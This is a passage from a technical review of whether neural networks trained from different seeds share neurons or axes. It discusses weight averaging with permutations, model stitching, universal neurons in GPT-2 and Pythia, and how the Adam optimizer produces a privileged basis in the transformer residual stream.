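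The retrained layers could not reverse the rotations exactly, although they could have done so in a linear network. The error rose as more layers were rotated and frozen, until it was about as high as in a network whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error, especially when it was one of the later layers.

This is strong evidence of a privileged basis, since the ReLU stops the later layers from undoing the rotation. Those layers had a chance to adapt, so the damage is more than a mismatch that a little retraining would fix.

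The experiment cannot show whether the basis is convergent, because it involves only one trained network. A network trained from another seed might learn quite different axes that work equally well, as in the earlier pair of networks with four ReLUs each.

### Averaging the weights of two networks

Suppose network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its two units have incoming weights 1 and −1, and their outgoing weights are the same. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its incoming and outgoing weights are both −1 and 1. If we average each weight in A with the weight in the same position in B, every weight becomes zero, and the averaged network returns 0 for every input. If we swap B's units first, the average is identical to A.

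For real networks, researchers measure the damage at every mixture of the two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B. If L is the loss or the error rate, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ_A + (1−α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1−α)L(θ_B)]

as α goes from 0 to 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, measured barriers between networks trained from different seeds without reordering any units. For a wide network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits, the barrier was 0.02. For a VGG-16 or a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.90, so the averaged network did no better than guessing among the ten categories. They conjectured that the order of the units causes most of the barrier, and that if the networks are wide enough,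 most solutions that ordinary training finds can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They proved this for networks with one hidden layer at their random starting weights.

Even if the conjecture is true, independently trained networks might not consist of the same units in a different order, because averaging might work even when units match only loosely.

### How Git Re-Basin finds the permutation

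Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three ways to search for a good reordering. Activation matching pairs the units of each layer one to one by their activations, much as Li and colleagues did in 2015. Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering π that makes

‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖²

as small as possible. This is difficult because reordering one layer's units also rearranges the incoming weights of the next layer, so the layers can't be matched separately. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard once a network has more than two layers of weights. But if the order of every other layer stays fixed, finding the best order for one layer is an ordinary one-to-one matching problem. Their algorithm solves it for each layer in turn and repeats until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds to a few minutes. The third method adjusts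 the permutation to reduce the loss of the averaged network. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

All three methods removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for very wide ResNet20s but not for those of standard width. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions to a task that no reordering can connect, so connectivity must depend on which solutions training finds as well as the architecture. They also could not find a connecting reordering early in training. A failed search does not refute the conjecture, though, because a ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible reorderings.

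*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) also points out that these experiments only show that a network can be reordered to fit one other network at a time. If every network had the same units, a single reordering of each would make them all fit together. The paper found early signs of this among three networks at once, where barriers fell as width increased.

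### Averaging units that match only weakly

Averages of standard deep networks often fail even after their units are reordered. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) traced much of the problem to weak matches between units in *REPAIR*. If two matched units have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times the original. Jordan and colleagues typically found correlations of about 0.4, so the averaged unit keeps about 70% of the variance. The loss appears to compound from layer to layer. By the last layers of an averaged VGG and an averaged ResNet50, the variance had fallen more than tenfold, and the units barely responded to differences between images.

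The REPAIR method rescales and shifts each channel of the averaged network so that its mean and standard deviation are the averages of those in the two original networks.

| Networks averaged after reordering | Accuracy before REPAIR | Accuracy after REPAIR | Remaining barrier (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% | 1.5 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% | 20.1 |
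| ResNet50 of double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% | 12.9 |

This also explains why Ainsworth and colleagues could remove the barrier without such a correction. They used ResNets with layer normalization, which rescales the activations whenever the network runs. Jordan and colleagues compared it with batch normalization, the usual choice, which applies a fixed scale after training. In ResNet20s of eight times the standard width, the averaged network reached 90.3% accuracy with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. REPAIR raised these figures to 93.2% and 94.4%.

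The correlation of 0.4 matters more than the accuracy for questions about individual neurons, because it means a unit's partner accounts for only 16% of its variance. Two networks can therefore be averaged with little loss of accuracy even when their matched units share little of their variance.

### Rotations and other symmetries in transformers

A transformer can be rewritten in more ways than a ReLU network without changing its output. As described earlier, its residual stream can be rotated. Its attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, can be reordered. Within a head, one can multiply the query weights W_Q by any invertible matrix M and the key weights W_K by the transposed inverse of M, because attention depends only on the product

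(XW_Q M)(XW_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ

where X holds the head's inputs. The units of the feed-forward layers can only be reordered and, in some designs, rescaled.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained small vision transformers and small GPT-2-style language models from different starting weights. They aligned each pair of models using their weights, then adjusted the alignment to lower the loss of the averaged model. For comparison, they repeated the procedure allowing only permutations of the residual stream.

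| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Residual stream reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These barriers are measured in loss instead of accuracy. Allowing rotations removed the barrier in both vision experiments and most of the remaining barrier in the language models. This suggests that the residual streams differ by more than the order of their axes, which fits with Kapoor and colleagues' results in vision transformers, where they found no common axes.

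In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach to much larger pretrained models. They also allowed transformations inside the attention heads and adjusted both models instead of just one. The barrier fell from 6.28 to 0.18 for two Pythia-160M models and from 4.60 to 0.23 for Pythia-1B. A barrier of 0.18 corresponds to a rise of about 20% in perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Two large vision transformers could be mixed in any proportion and still reach at least 69% accuracy on ImageNet. The barrier stayed low for Pythia-6.9B but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine whether two models can be averaged.

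These results provide little evidence about the feed-forward units, the part of a transformer where individual neurons are most likely to matter. In both studies, the feed-forward permutations came from weight matching, and further training left them essentially unchanged. But in the pretrained models, weight matching alone reduced the Pythia-160M barrier only to 6.04 and raised the Pythia-410M barrier from 4.99 to 5.65. Most of the improvement came from adjusting the rotations and the attention heads. Repeating the procedure with randomly paired feed-forward units would show how much their pairing contributes.

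### Why wider networks are easier to average

Barriers fall as networks get wider, which could mean that their units become more alike. Brown and colleagues tested this by training pairs of ResNet20s at widths from standard to 32 times standard. As width increased, the barrier after reordering fell steadily, but the average correlation between matched units stayed nearly flat and far below 1. Something other than better matches must make wide networks easier to average.

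They suggest that wide networks tolerate noise better, which would let each network keep working when the other's weights are mixed in, even if those weights are unrelated to its own. Two more measurements support this. The barrier without any reordering also fell with width, as did the loss of accuracy when they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. A random network has learned no features, so shared units can't explain the improvement in that case.

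Permuting neurons reduces barriers between networks of ordinary width, so the weak matches help. But a low barrier between wide networks makes their neurons look more similar than they are.

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons, then compared the results with averages taken after weight matching.

| Networks (width relative to standard) | Accuracy lost without reordering (percentage points) | Accuracy lost after weight matching (percentage points) |
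|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (16×), handwritten digits | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected (16×), clothing images | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 (16×), CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 (32×), CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The figures are averages over only three pairs and vary widely, so they don't establish that reordering does harm. But reordering was clearly unnecessary, because accuracy stayed high even when one network's units were shuffled at random before averaging, which left units in the same position unrelated.

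Ito and colleagues attribute this to how few units each wide network uses. Most units are nearly inactive, and the active units of the two networks barely overlap. Each network's weights also respond only weakly to the other network's activations. The averaged network therefore behaves like both networks running side by side at reduced strength.

The simplest case has one hidden layer of four units without biases. Network A uses only units 1 and 2, and network B uses only units 3 and 4, with all other weights at zero. Averaging halves every incoming and outgoing weight, so each unit contributes a quarter of what it did before, and the output is (f_A + f_B)/4. Dividing by 4 doesn't change which category scores highest, so the averaged network chooses the same category as it would if the two networks' outputs were added. Averaging works here because the two networks use different units.

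The effect depends on weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training and tends to make a network use few directions. Most of the experiments used a weight decay of 0.003, but at 0.0001 the averages of the VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers. Ito and colleagues tested only image classifiers, mostly on simple datasets, so this mechanism may not explain every successful average of wide networks.

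### Why untrained networks can match better than trained ones

Brown and colleagues also found that, at all but the narrowest widths, units matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. They regard this as evidence against convergent axes. The finding seems to contradict Khosla and Williams's result that trained networks match better along their own axes than after a random rotation.

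Both results can be true because they use different baselines. Rotating a trained network changes only its axes. An untrained network also differs in its span and in how strongly its activity varies along each direction. If the untrained network's activity varies along fewer directions, the chance level is higher.

Suppose two networks have layers of 256 units. Before training, their activity varies equally along the same 20 directions, and their axes are unrelated. A typical unit's best match among the other network's 256 units then has a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. After training, activity varies along 128 shared directions, and the chance correlation falls to about 0.25. If training also gives some units real counterparts, the average best-match correlation might be 0.35 instead.

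| Pair of networks | Average correlation with the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Both untrained | 0.6 |
| Both trained, native axes | 0.35 |
| Both trained, one randomly rotated | 0.25 |

In this made-up case, training both creates counterparts and lowers the match score. We would have to measure whether real untrained networks use so few directions, but it is plausible in the first layer. Neighboring pixels are usually so similar that a random filter responds mainly to the overall color and brightness of its image patch.

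The rotation test is the better test of convergence because it isolates the axes. Results differ between studies even on whether untrained networks score higher or lower than trained ones. Kapoor and colleagues found lower scores in untrained networks.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 as a way to test whether one network can use another's internal activations. The lower layers of network B feed into the upper layers of network A through a simple connecting layer s, so the combined network computes

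A_upper(s(B_lower(x)))

Researchers freeze both networks and train only the stitching layer s. The stitching penalty is the stitched network's error minus that of the original network A. How to interpret a small penalty depends on which transformations s can perform.

| Connecting layer | What a small penalty shows |
|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | A's upper layers can use B's units as they are, in the same positions |
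| Permutation | They can use B's individual units after reordering |
| Rotation | They can use B's activations after a change of axes that keeps all distances |
| Linear map | They can get what they need from weighted sums of B's units |

An identity connection would fail even if the two networks had exactly the same units in a different order. A permutation can correct for the order and is the most direct test of whether individual units are interchangeable. A linear map can undo any rotation, so its success doesn't show whether individual units match.

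Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched networks together mainly with linear maps. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, the penalty was at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, and the penalty was at most 5 points. To check that the connecting layer wasn't simply learning the task, they also used an untrained network for the lower layers. The penalty was then large, especially when the connection was deep in the network.

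CKA gave much less consistent results for the same kinds of pairs, and sometimes gave very low similarity scores to networks that differed only in their seed. Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching is more informative because it ignores differences that don't affect the task. For example, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with another network, but a connecting layer could give those units zero weight.

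The same tolerance makes a small penalty easy to overinterpret. In a deep layer, images may already cluster by category. A linear map trained on the labels can then move each of B's clusters to a region that A's upper layers classify as that category, even if the two networks arrange the images within each category quite differently. This objection applies less to the least-squares maps that Csiszárik and colleagues inserted between networks, because they fitted those maps to activations, not labels.

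### Sharing the early layers

If different seeds lead to different axes, giving two networks the same early layers might make their later units more similar. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second network, froze them, and trained the second network's remaining layers from new random weights. Sharing only two blocks sharply raised the correlation between matched units in later layers, in ConvNeXt networks (a newer convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Stitching with an identity connection also worked better.

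The correlation already allows for reordering, so the shared blocks must do more than put the same units in the same positions. But part of the increase may come from these architectures, in which each block adds its output to a running sum. The shared blocks' output therefore remains in the later layers of both networks. If the correlations are computed from that sum, they would rise even if the later blocks had learned unrelated things. Measuring only what each later block adds would avoid this.

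Brown and colleagues suspected that this running sum might hold the later axes in place by carrying the early axes upward. They tested this by modifying a ResNet-20 so that no ReLU acted on the sum. The results barely changed, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on whether the sum is purely linear. As with averaging, making the ResNet-20s wider made identity stitching easier but made little difference to the correlation between units.

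Fixing some of the weights in a layer can also influence which unit learns which feature. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied layers in which some weights have the same fixed values in every training run. This makes the units formally different, but it doesn't always stop them from swapping roles. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and the second is always a tenth of the first. A unit that can use only the first input can compute that input's value with a weight of 1, while a unit that can use only the second needs a weight of 10. Training tends to favor small weights, so the feature will usually end up in the first unit. If the inputs were equally large, neither unit would have an advantage, and the feature could still end up in different units with different seeds.

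Bürgin and colleagues show that the layers of independently trained networks can be merged without reordering their units when the fixed weights make one assignment of features to units clearly better than all the others. Their analysis assumes that separate runs learn roughly the same features and differ mainly in which units represent them. The flat correlations in Brown and colleagues' wide networks suggest that this assumption often fails for individual units.

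## Recurring neurons and axes in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image networks. In transformer language models, researchers have looked for recurring axes in two places. One is the feed-forward part of each block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has hidden units like those of an ordinary network. A hidden unit reads the residual stream x and writes back

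σ(w_in·x + b)·w_out

where w_in and w_out are its incoming and outgoing weights and b is its bias. The activation function σ acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the block computes.

Models could also share axes in the residual stream. This would be more surprising than sharing them in the MLPs, because a model could use rotated axes in the residual stream almost equally well.

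### Counting the MLP neurons that recur

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different seeds. For each MLP neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most with its own over 100 million tokens of text. Unlike the 2015 search, theirs covered every layer, so a neuron's best match could be at a different depth, but most were at similar depths.

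With so many candidates, some will correlate by chance. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which is close to a random rotation, and repeated the search among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

average over the other models of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

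They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron's correlation with its best partners in the four other models averages 0.8, and the baseline from the best random mixtures averages 0.2. Its excess is 0.6, so it counts as universal. With the same baseline, a neuron whose best partners average 0.6 would fail, although it would pass the plain threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used. A neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or higher can't qualify even if every other model contains an exact copy of it.

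In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%) counted as universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because Pythia-160M has as many MLP neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of the share of universal neurons.

A neuron that had a close match in one model usually had one in all of them. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.05 higher in the best-matching model than in the worst-matching one, or 0.1 higher for universal neurons. Mostly the same neurons therefore seem to recur across seeds.

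### What the universal neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues labeled every token with properties such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun" and calculated how much of a neuron's variance each property explained. They used several hundred of these automated tests, along with manual inspection, to sort many of the universal neurons into families.

| Family | What its neurons respond to | Where they are most common |
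|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or word fragment | First two layers |
| Position | How far the token is from the start of the text | First three layers |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada | Not stated |

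The unigram family includes neurons that respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one such neuron was universal.

Universal neurons also differ statistically from the rest: they have large weights and are usually inactive, but occasionally respond strongly. For most other neurons, the values before the activation function roughly follow a bell curve, as a random mixture of many independent signals would. In this respect these neurons resemble arbitrary axes, even though the activation function acts on each of them separately.

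Many universal neurons have near-duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text. Several neurons can share a best partner in this search, so there must be fewer distinct recurring features than universal neurons. However, few of the near-duplicates have nearly identical weights, so they may respond alike to common inputs and differently to rare ones.

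### Roles that recur without matched neurons

A neuron can also be classified by its effect on the rest of the model. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a set of related tokens (such as years between 1700 and 2050), and suppression neurons, which lower it. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by favoring tokens that begin with a space over those that don't. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers are one of these three types.

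All five GPT-2 medium models arranged these roles in the same order. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. This is a looser kind of recurrence than a match between individual neurons, since two models could each have a hundred suppression neurons without any in one closely matching any in the other.

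Two rarer types of neuron affect predictions indirectly. An "entropy neuron" in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model has large outgoing weights but hardly favors any token over another. When active, it increases the size of the residual stream, so the final normalization step shrinks everything else and the predictions become less confident. Other neurons cause an attention head to attend to the beginning-of-text token, which effectively switches the head off because it has little to copy from that token. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed both effects by changing the neurons' activations.

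### When universal neurons appear and what happens without them

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They used the same excess correlation measure but calculated it separately for each pair of models, on 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
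| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

By the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons was already more than four-fifths of its value at the last checkpoint. Most of these neurons must therefore emerge in the first quarter of training, but the checkpoints can't show exactly when. In the table, each 0.1 change in the threshold roughly halves or doubles the count, so "1 to 5% of neurons" reflects one cutoff on a continuous scale rather than a distinct class.

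More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the lower-middle ones. Turnover may still be considerable. If exactly 80% of the universal neurons at 100,000 steps had persisted, about a third of those at 200,000 steps would have been new. Some of that turnover probably comes from neurons near the threshold whose correlations changed only slightly.

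Nandan and colleagues tested whether the models rely on these neurons by setting the neurons' outputs to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that early unigram neurons add to the model's stored information about each token.

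Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the non-universal neurons barely changed the model's predictions. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. They call these neurons "control" neurons when describing their method, so they may have removed only a sample of them. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, and removing any neuron with large weights should do more damage. Comparing universal neurons with non-universal neurons that have equally large weights and come from the same layers would show whether recurrence itself predicts importance.

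### Rotating the residual stream of twelve models

De Varda and colleagues looked for shared axes in the residual stream. They studied 12 language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were versions of Mamba, a non-transformer architecture that also has a residual stream. They ran the same 627 sentences through each model and averaged its activations over the tokens in each sentence.

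They then used the rotation test with held-out matching to compare Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. For each pair, they rotated one model and then the other, and averaged the results over four depths.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 12 pairs, native axes | 0.27 |
| All 12 pairs, one model randomly rotated | 0.25 |
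| Two seeds of Pythia-160M, native axes | 0.30 |

Native axes matched better than rotated axes in all 12 pairs, by an average of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The gap was almost the same at every depth, at 0.022 a quarter of the way up the network and 0.020 at the top.

The two Pythia-160M models, trained from different seeds, had the highest match score, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Training two models by the same recipe therefore seems to make the spaces they use more alike without adding many shared axes.

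A few coordinates of the residual stream take on extremely large values, mostly at particular tokens, which can make these scores harder to interpret. De Varda and colleagues therefore left out the first token of each sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token, because these often had activations far larger than the rest. They also scaled every coordinate to the same variance, apparently before rotating. Without this scaling, a rotation would mix the largest coordinates into every new axis, making the new axes resemble one another. The score could then fall even if the two models had no axes in common.

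The same test with brain scans of people reading these sentences gave much weaker matches. The native axes again matched better than rotated ones, averaging 0.065 and 0.071 in two experiments, compared with 0.054 and 0.052.

### Linguistic features and the best rotation

De Varda and colleagues also tested whether native axes line up with known linguistic features, because an axis's recurrence across models does not establish whether it is linguistically meaningful. They searched for the single coordinate that best tracked each feature, and then for the rotation that would give the best match.

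| Feature | Native minus rotated | Models in which native was better | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Category membership (caterpillars are insects, not gems) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| How strongly a word relates to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
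| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

For every feature, the best rotation beat the native axes in all 12 models, by far more than the native axes beat random ones. A single rotation fitted to all the tasks at once gave scores within 0.015 of those in the table, so the advantage doesn't come from fitting a separate rotation to each feature.

The large gap is not very surprising, because when the target is a single label, the search only has to point one axis in the direction that best predicts it. The best-rotation score therefore mainly measures how well a weighted sum of coordinates can predict the label. The tasks have 23 targets in total, and a residual stream has at least 768 axes, enough to give each target its own. The native axes would do as well only if each property the researchers chose happened to have its own coordinate in the model.

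Comparing two models is more demanding, because a rotation has to improve the matches for hundreds of coordinates at once. The best rotation also scored well above the native axes for every pair. The search may have missed better rotations, because it used fewer than 400 training sentences to fit a rotation with nearly 300,000 adjustable numbers in the smallest models.

De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical" because the native score falls between the random score and the best one. They suggest that this result reflects a compromise, though they did not test the explanation. Assigning separate coordinates to different kinds of information would reduce interference, but a model has more information to represent than coordinates.

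### Sparser readouts

De Varda and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts each linguistic feature from all the coordinates of the residual stream, and measured how unevenly the weights were distributed across coordinates. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates in the native axes than after a random rotation.

The result shows that the native axes are special within each model, but not that they recur across models. Rotating the axes also rotates the list of regression weights, and a random rotation makes almost any long list look like draws from a bell curve. The native weights would therefore differ from the rotated ones even if every model concentrated its information on different axes. De Varda and colleagues fitted the regression that reads each feature from a small group of units. The model's later layers may use other directions, although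 the researchers describe the model itself as reading from those units.

### Spaces agree early, axes late

To find out when the common axes develop, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and at 29 points in training. Before training, the average gap between native and rotated scores was 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero. By the end of training, the gap was 0.014 (confidence interval 0.010 to 0.018) and had grown at all five sizes. Training therefore creates most of the gap, although the architecture may contribute a little.

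The gap grew mostly after about 60 billion tokens and was still widening when training ended at 300 billion. In all but the smallest model, though, both the native and the rotated match scores peaked after about a billion tokens, dropped, and then partly recovered.

This result helps show when the axes settle, which the rotation scores of Kapoor and colleagues could not. Those scores leveled off early in training for Pythia-160M. The two results suggest that independently trained language models develop similar spaces early and their few shared axes much later.

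### How much a gap of 0.02 shows

A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of a coordinate's variance, and a correlation of 0.25 to about 6%. So for a typical coordinate, the best match among another model's native axes explains about one percentage point more variance than the best match among random axes.

The gap's consistency shows that it is real, but it could still be too small to matter, since even a tiny difference between such broad averages would appear in almost every pair. The 12 pairs are also not independent. They all include Pythia-160M, so anything unusual about that model's axes would affect all 12 results. The five sizes in the training experiment provide some separate evidence, though only within the Pythia family.

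As with the image networks, the average can't show how many axes recur. If the chance level is 0.25, exact copies of about 3% of the coordinates, or roughly 21 of the 768 in Pythia-160M, would raise the average by 0.021. The average would rise by the same amount if every coordinate had a partner slightly better than chance and none had a close one. A few genuine matches would be worth studying individually, but slightly better matches everywhere would be of little use for applying a description of one model's axes to another.

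A gap this small could also have escaped Kapoor and colleagues, who found no sign of common axes in vision transformers.

### How Adam treats some directions differently

Since the residual stream has no activation function of its own, something else must make its axes special. The leading suspect is Adam, the training algorithm mentioned earlier. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient (the direction and rate at which the weight affects the loss) and v for the square of the gradient. It then changes the weight by

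−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η sets the overall step size and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because each weight has its own v, the steps depend on the axes in which the weights are stored.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to (3, 1). On its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, so it moves both weights equally, in proportion to (1, 1). Along the diagonal axes from the earlier two-unit example, the same gradient is (2.83, 1.41). Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1), but in the original axes this step is (1.41, 0). Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, while gradient descent would take the same step in either case.

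In 2023, Elhage and colleagues settled on the Adam optimizer as the cause by ruling out others. They measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest and equals 3 for a bell curve. If features pointed in random directions relative to the axes, an activation vector's coordinates would look like draws from a bell curve. In their 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis was far above 3, but randomly rotating the activations brought it to almost exactly 3.

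Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a block reads from the residual stream or writes to it. When every block used the same rotation, the large values disappeared from the residual stream but reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks' weights act on. When each block had a different rotation, the large values almost vanished everywhere. Both models learned as well as the original. The large values therefore follow the axes in which training updates the weights, and they depend on several blocks sharing those axes. The Adam optimizer was the most likely remaining cause, but they did not train a model without it.

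In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested whether Adam produces the unusual axes. They trained a 12-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum, whose updates don't depend on the choice of axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. The two models reached the same loss, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps. This is direct evidence that Adam produced the unusual axes, but only in one very small model.

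### Newer tests of the Adam explanation

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested Adam's dependence on axes more directly with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated coordinates calculated from the gradients during training. They also varied the design of the transformer block. Their version of kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates are equally large and rises toward the number of coordinates as one grows much larger than the rest.

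| Block design (models of 125 million parameters) | Adam | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with normalization before each part | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| No standard normalization layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP still adapts the step size for each coordinate, so the large drop in the standard design must come from the choice of axes. But changing the block while keeping Adam also removed most of the effect. He et al. conclude that extreme coordinates result from an interaction between Adam and the normalization layers.

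Park, Lee and colleagues also found more than one cause in a larger experiment, reported in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, replacing Adam with Muon, which transforms each gradient matrix as a whole instead of scaling its entries one by one.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
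|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon for every layer | 361.35 |
| Muon, with changes to normalization and embeddings | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon removed most of the excess kurtosis, but a substantial amount remained. Park and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the normalization layers, which usually learn a separate scale for each coordinate. They replaced these scales with a single scale shared by all coordinates. They kept Adam for the embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, and added learned matrices to spread any large values over many coordinates.

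A common scale does not remove the large values on its own. They remained when Elhage and colleagues made the same change in 2023 while still using Adam. Either the optimizer or the architecture can therefore cause a model to develop unusual axes, even when the other treats all axes alike.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) generalizes the two-weight example by proving that any update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately must depend on the axes. Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but used rotated axes inside their attention heads. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of query and key weights that determine attention differed by 56% in relative size. Adam therefore affects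 what a model learns as well as which coordinates grow large, at least inside attention heads.

*TWEO* (2025) traced an activation of 880 in one model to an alignment between two weight matrices in an MLP, and a formula based on those weights predicted 884. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that a very large coordinate is useful because normalization then shrinks all the others. Giving the model another way to control this scaling cut the peak activation from 1,960 to 988. Both accounts are compatible with a role for Adam, which could explain why the large value ends up on a single axis instead of being spread over many.

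### From unusual axes to shared ones

These experiments all measured whether a model's axes are unusual, but they did not test whether the same axes recur in another model. For example, Adam could make each model concentrate its activity on a few coordinates, but those coordinates could carry different information in every training run.

The extreme coordinates also probably account for little of the match between models. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the most extreme values occur at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. A nearly constant value adds little to a correlation, and de Varda and colleagues excluded the first token, where such values often occur.

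De Varda and colleagues propose a way that Adam could produce shared axes. Adam scales the update to each of the MLP's outgoing weights separately, and these weights determine how much each hidden unit adds to each coordinate of the residual stream. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few hidden units, it will respond to the same things they do. If those units have counterparts in another model, the coordinate may have one too.

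The proposal fits the other findings reasonably well. Only a small percentage of MLP neurons are universal, so only a few coordinates could inherit close counterparts, which would produce a small gap. The timing fits too, since most universal neurons in GPT-2 small appear in the first quarter of training and the axes in Pythia's residual stream converge mostly later. But the timing results come from different models and different measures, and the proposal is untested. A direct test would be to train pairs of models from different seeds, some pairs with Adam and others with an optimizer that treats all axes alike, and compare how much a random rotation lowers the match in each. De Varda and colleagues also suggest checking whether the coordinates that recur across models are the ones that receive their input from universal neurons.

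## Matching features when neurons encode several at once

Independently trained networks might share individual units, or only the spaces their units span. An intermediate possibility is that they share a particular set of directions, one for each feature, that don't line up with the units of either network.

Superposition makes it plausible that a neuron encodes several features at once. A layer in superposition encodes more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A layer of n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

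### Three features in two units

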